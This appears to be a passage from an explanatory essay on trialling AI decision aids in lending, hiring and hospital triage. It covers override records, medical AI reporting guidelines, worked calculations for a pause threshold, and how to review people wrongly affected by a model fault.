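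In hiring, the equivalent is to interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants, without promising any of them the job. This takes perhaps an hour per person. Li and colleagues studied algorithms that explore in this way, but on past data. They describe a randomised comparison of screening methods as the ideal.

A triage trial should not randomly assign patients to a lower urgency, because that could kill someone. The hospital also doesn't need to do this, because clinicians will examine low-priority patients anyway. It can instead randomise the weeks in which nurses see the system's advice.

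### Recording overrides and reporting the trial

For each reviewed file, the lender records the data and output the reviewer saw, the model version, the final decision and a short reason for it. Later it adds the outcome. At a minute per file, this takes 10 hours over the trial. These records and the two checks on reviewers raise the total from 120 hours for the basic review to about 174.

The outcomes matter because a poor decision can come with a persuasive reason. *Better Together* cites a 2017 study by Hoffman and colleagues in which managers overrode the scores from a job test. The people they hired left sooner than those the algorithm would have chosen. Tenure is only one measure of a good hire, but without measuring it the employer might have taken the overrides for good judgement.

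Nurses have no time to write reasons during a busy shift. They could pick a reason, such as "looks worse than the readings suggest", from a short list, and a colleague could ask about unusual cases afterwards.

Medicine has reporting guidelines that lenders and employers could borrow. One of them, DECIDE-AI, covers small, early trials in which an AI advises clinicians on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, how people work with the system, and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The items include the intended users and the system's place in patient care.

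*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general standard for reporting randomised trials, including the skills that users need and how they handle the system's inputs and outputs. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan written before the trial. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that researchers should document from the start how clinicians review and override a model's recommendations, without waiting to establish its accuracy.

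*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. The median trial met 90% of the requirements, but only 10 trials explicitly reported using the guideline, and many did not state the version of the algorithm. This omission is serious when a model can change during a trial, as one did in the Boston chatbot study.

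These guidelines help outsiders judge a trial, but they don't make the trial safe. A hospital could report every item and still have set its stopping threshold too high.

### Choosing a stopping threshold

The invented lender decides beforehand that it can tolerate a model that is wrong in 10% of its refusals while reviewers are checking them, but not one that is wrong in 20%. It uses the blind audit of 60 refusals to tell the two apart. If p is the true share of wrong refusals, the chance of finding exactly k of them is

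C(60, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(60 − k)

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from 60. Adding up these chances shows how often a threshold would mislead the lender. A false alarm pauses a tolerable model, and a miss lets an intolerable one continue.

| Pause when the audit finds | False alarm, if 10% are wrong | Miss, if 20% are wrong | Miss, if 25% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong refusals | 25% | 7% | 1% |
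| 10 wrong refusals | 7% | 21% | 5% |
| 12 wrong refusals | 1% | 45% | 15% |

The exact chances are slightly lower, because the audit covers a tenth of a fixed set of 600 files.

A threshold of eight is better for applicants than a threshold of ten, and staff can manage the extra work from its false alarms. During a pause, staff have to read all 100 applications a day, which takes 20 hours instead of 6, so a false alarm that lasts two days adds 28 hours. If the lender misses an error rate of 20%, the model wrongly refuses 120 people instead of 60. If reviewers catch half of these mistakes, 60 people stay wrongly refused instead of 30. A lender that wants fewer false alarms and fewer misses can audit 120 refusals and pause at 18 wrong ones, which reduces the false alarm rate to 5% and the miss rate to 6%. That would take another 12 hours, or 24 with a matching number of approved files.

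All these figures assume the second reviewer recognises every wrong refusal. If she recognises only 80% of them, a true error rate of 20% looks like 16%, and the chance that a threshold of ten misses it rises from 21% to 50%. That is another reason to choose the lower threshold.

The lender should pause as soon as it finds the eighth wrong refusal, without waiting for all 60 audits. Pausing early does not cause extra false alarms, because later audits cannot lower the count. If the lender audits three files a day and the true error rate is 20%, it will find the eighth error after about 40 audits on average, on day 14. Auditing nine files a day in the first week and one a day afterwards would bring that forward to day 5 without increasing the total number of audits.

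One audit a day would be slow to detect a fault that begins later, so the lender also needs a faster alarm. If the model normally refuses 30% of applicants and assesses 100 a day, it will by chance refuse 45 or more on only about one day in 1,000. On such a day, the lender should pause the model until someone has checked the data. A similar alarm would have exposed the fault in Toronto almost at once, because the model flagged every kidney.

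Someone outside the project should have the authority to pause the trial, and the organisers should publish the threshold for pausing before the trial starts. A dated public registration makes it harder to change the threshold later. Henkel and Jabarian registered the call-centre experiment reported in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) with an analysis plan, although the entry is dated three days after the trial began.

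An employer can add each group's selection rate to its stopping rule if the groups are large enough. A triage trial should pause after even one patient is treated dangerously late because the AI recommended a low priority. Waiting for eight errors would be indefensible. The hospital must then be able to return to ordinary triage within minutes, so nurses have to keep practising it.

### Reviewing everyone a fault has affected

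Suppose the lender pauses the trial after ten days because 20% of the model's 300 recommendations to refuse were wrong. Reviewers have corrected 30 of those 60 errors, but the other 30 wrongly refused applicants are still unidentified among the remaining 270 refusals. Rereading those 270 files would take 54 hours, and the lender should set aside the staff and money for this before the trial begins.

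Running the corrected model on the old applications can help the lender decide which files to read first. It shouldn't replace the second reading, because the correction may be incomplete. Reviewers who missed the errors should not recheck their own files. The lender then has to contact each person who was wrongly refused, offer the original loan and ask whether they borrowed elsewhere at a higher price. It should also look for loans that were wrongly approved because of the same fault, and offer easier terms to borrowers who can't afford the repayments.

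*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found repeated calls for clear responsibility and for plans to withdraw a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire models.

In hiring, a second review may come after the job has been filled, so an employer that has not reserved later vacancies should at least guarantee the applicant an interview for the next one. A hospital has to start with the patients still in the waiting room, then phone those who went home after a low rating. For some of them, the call will help only if it comes the same day.
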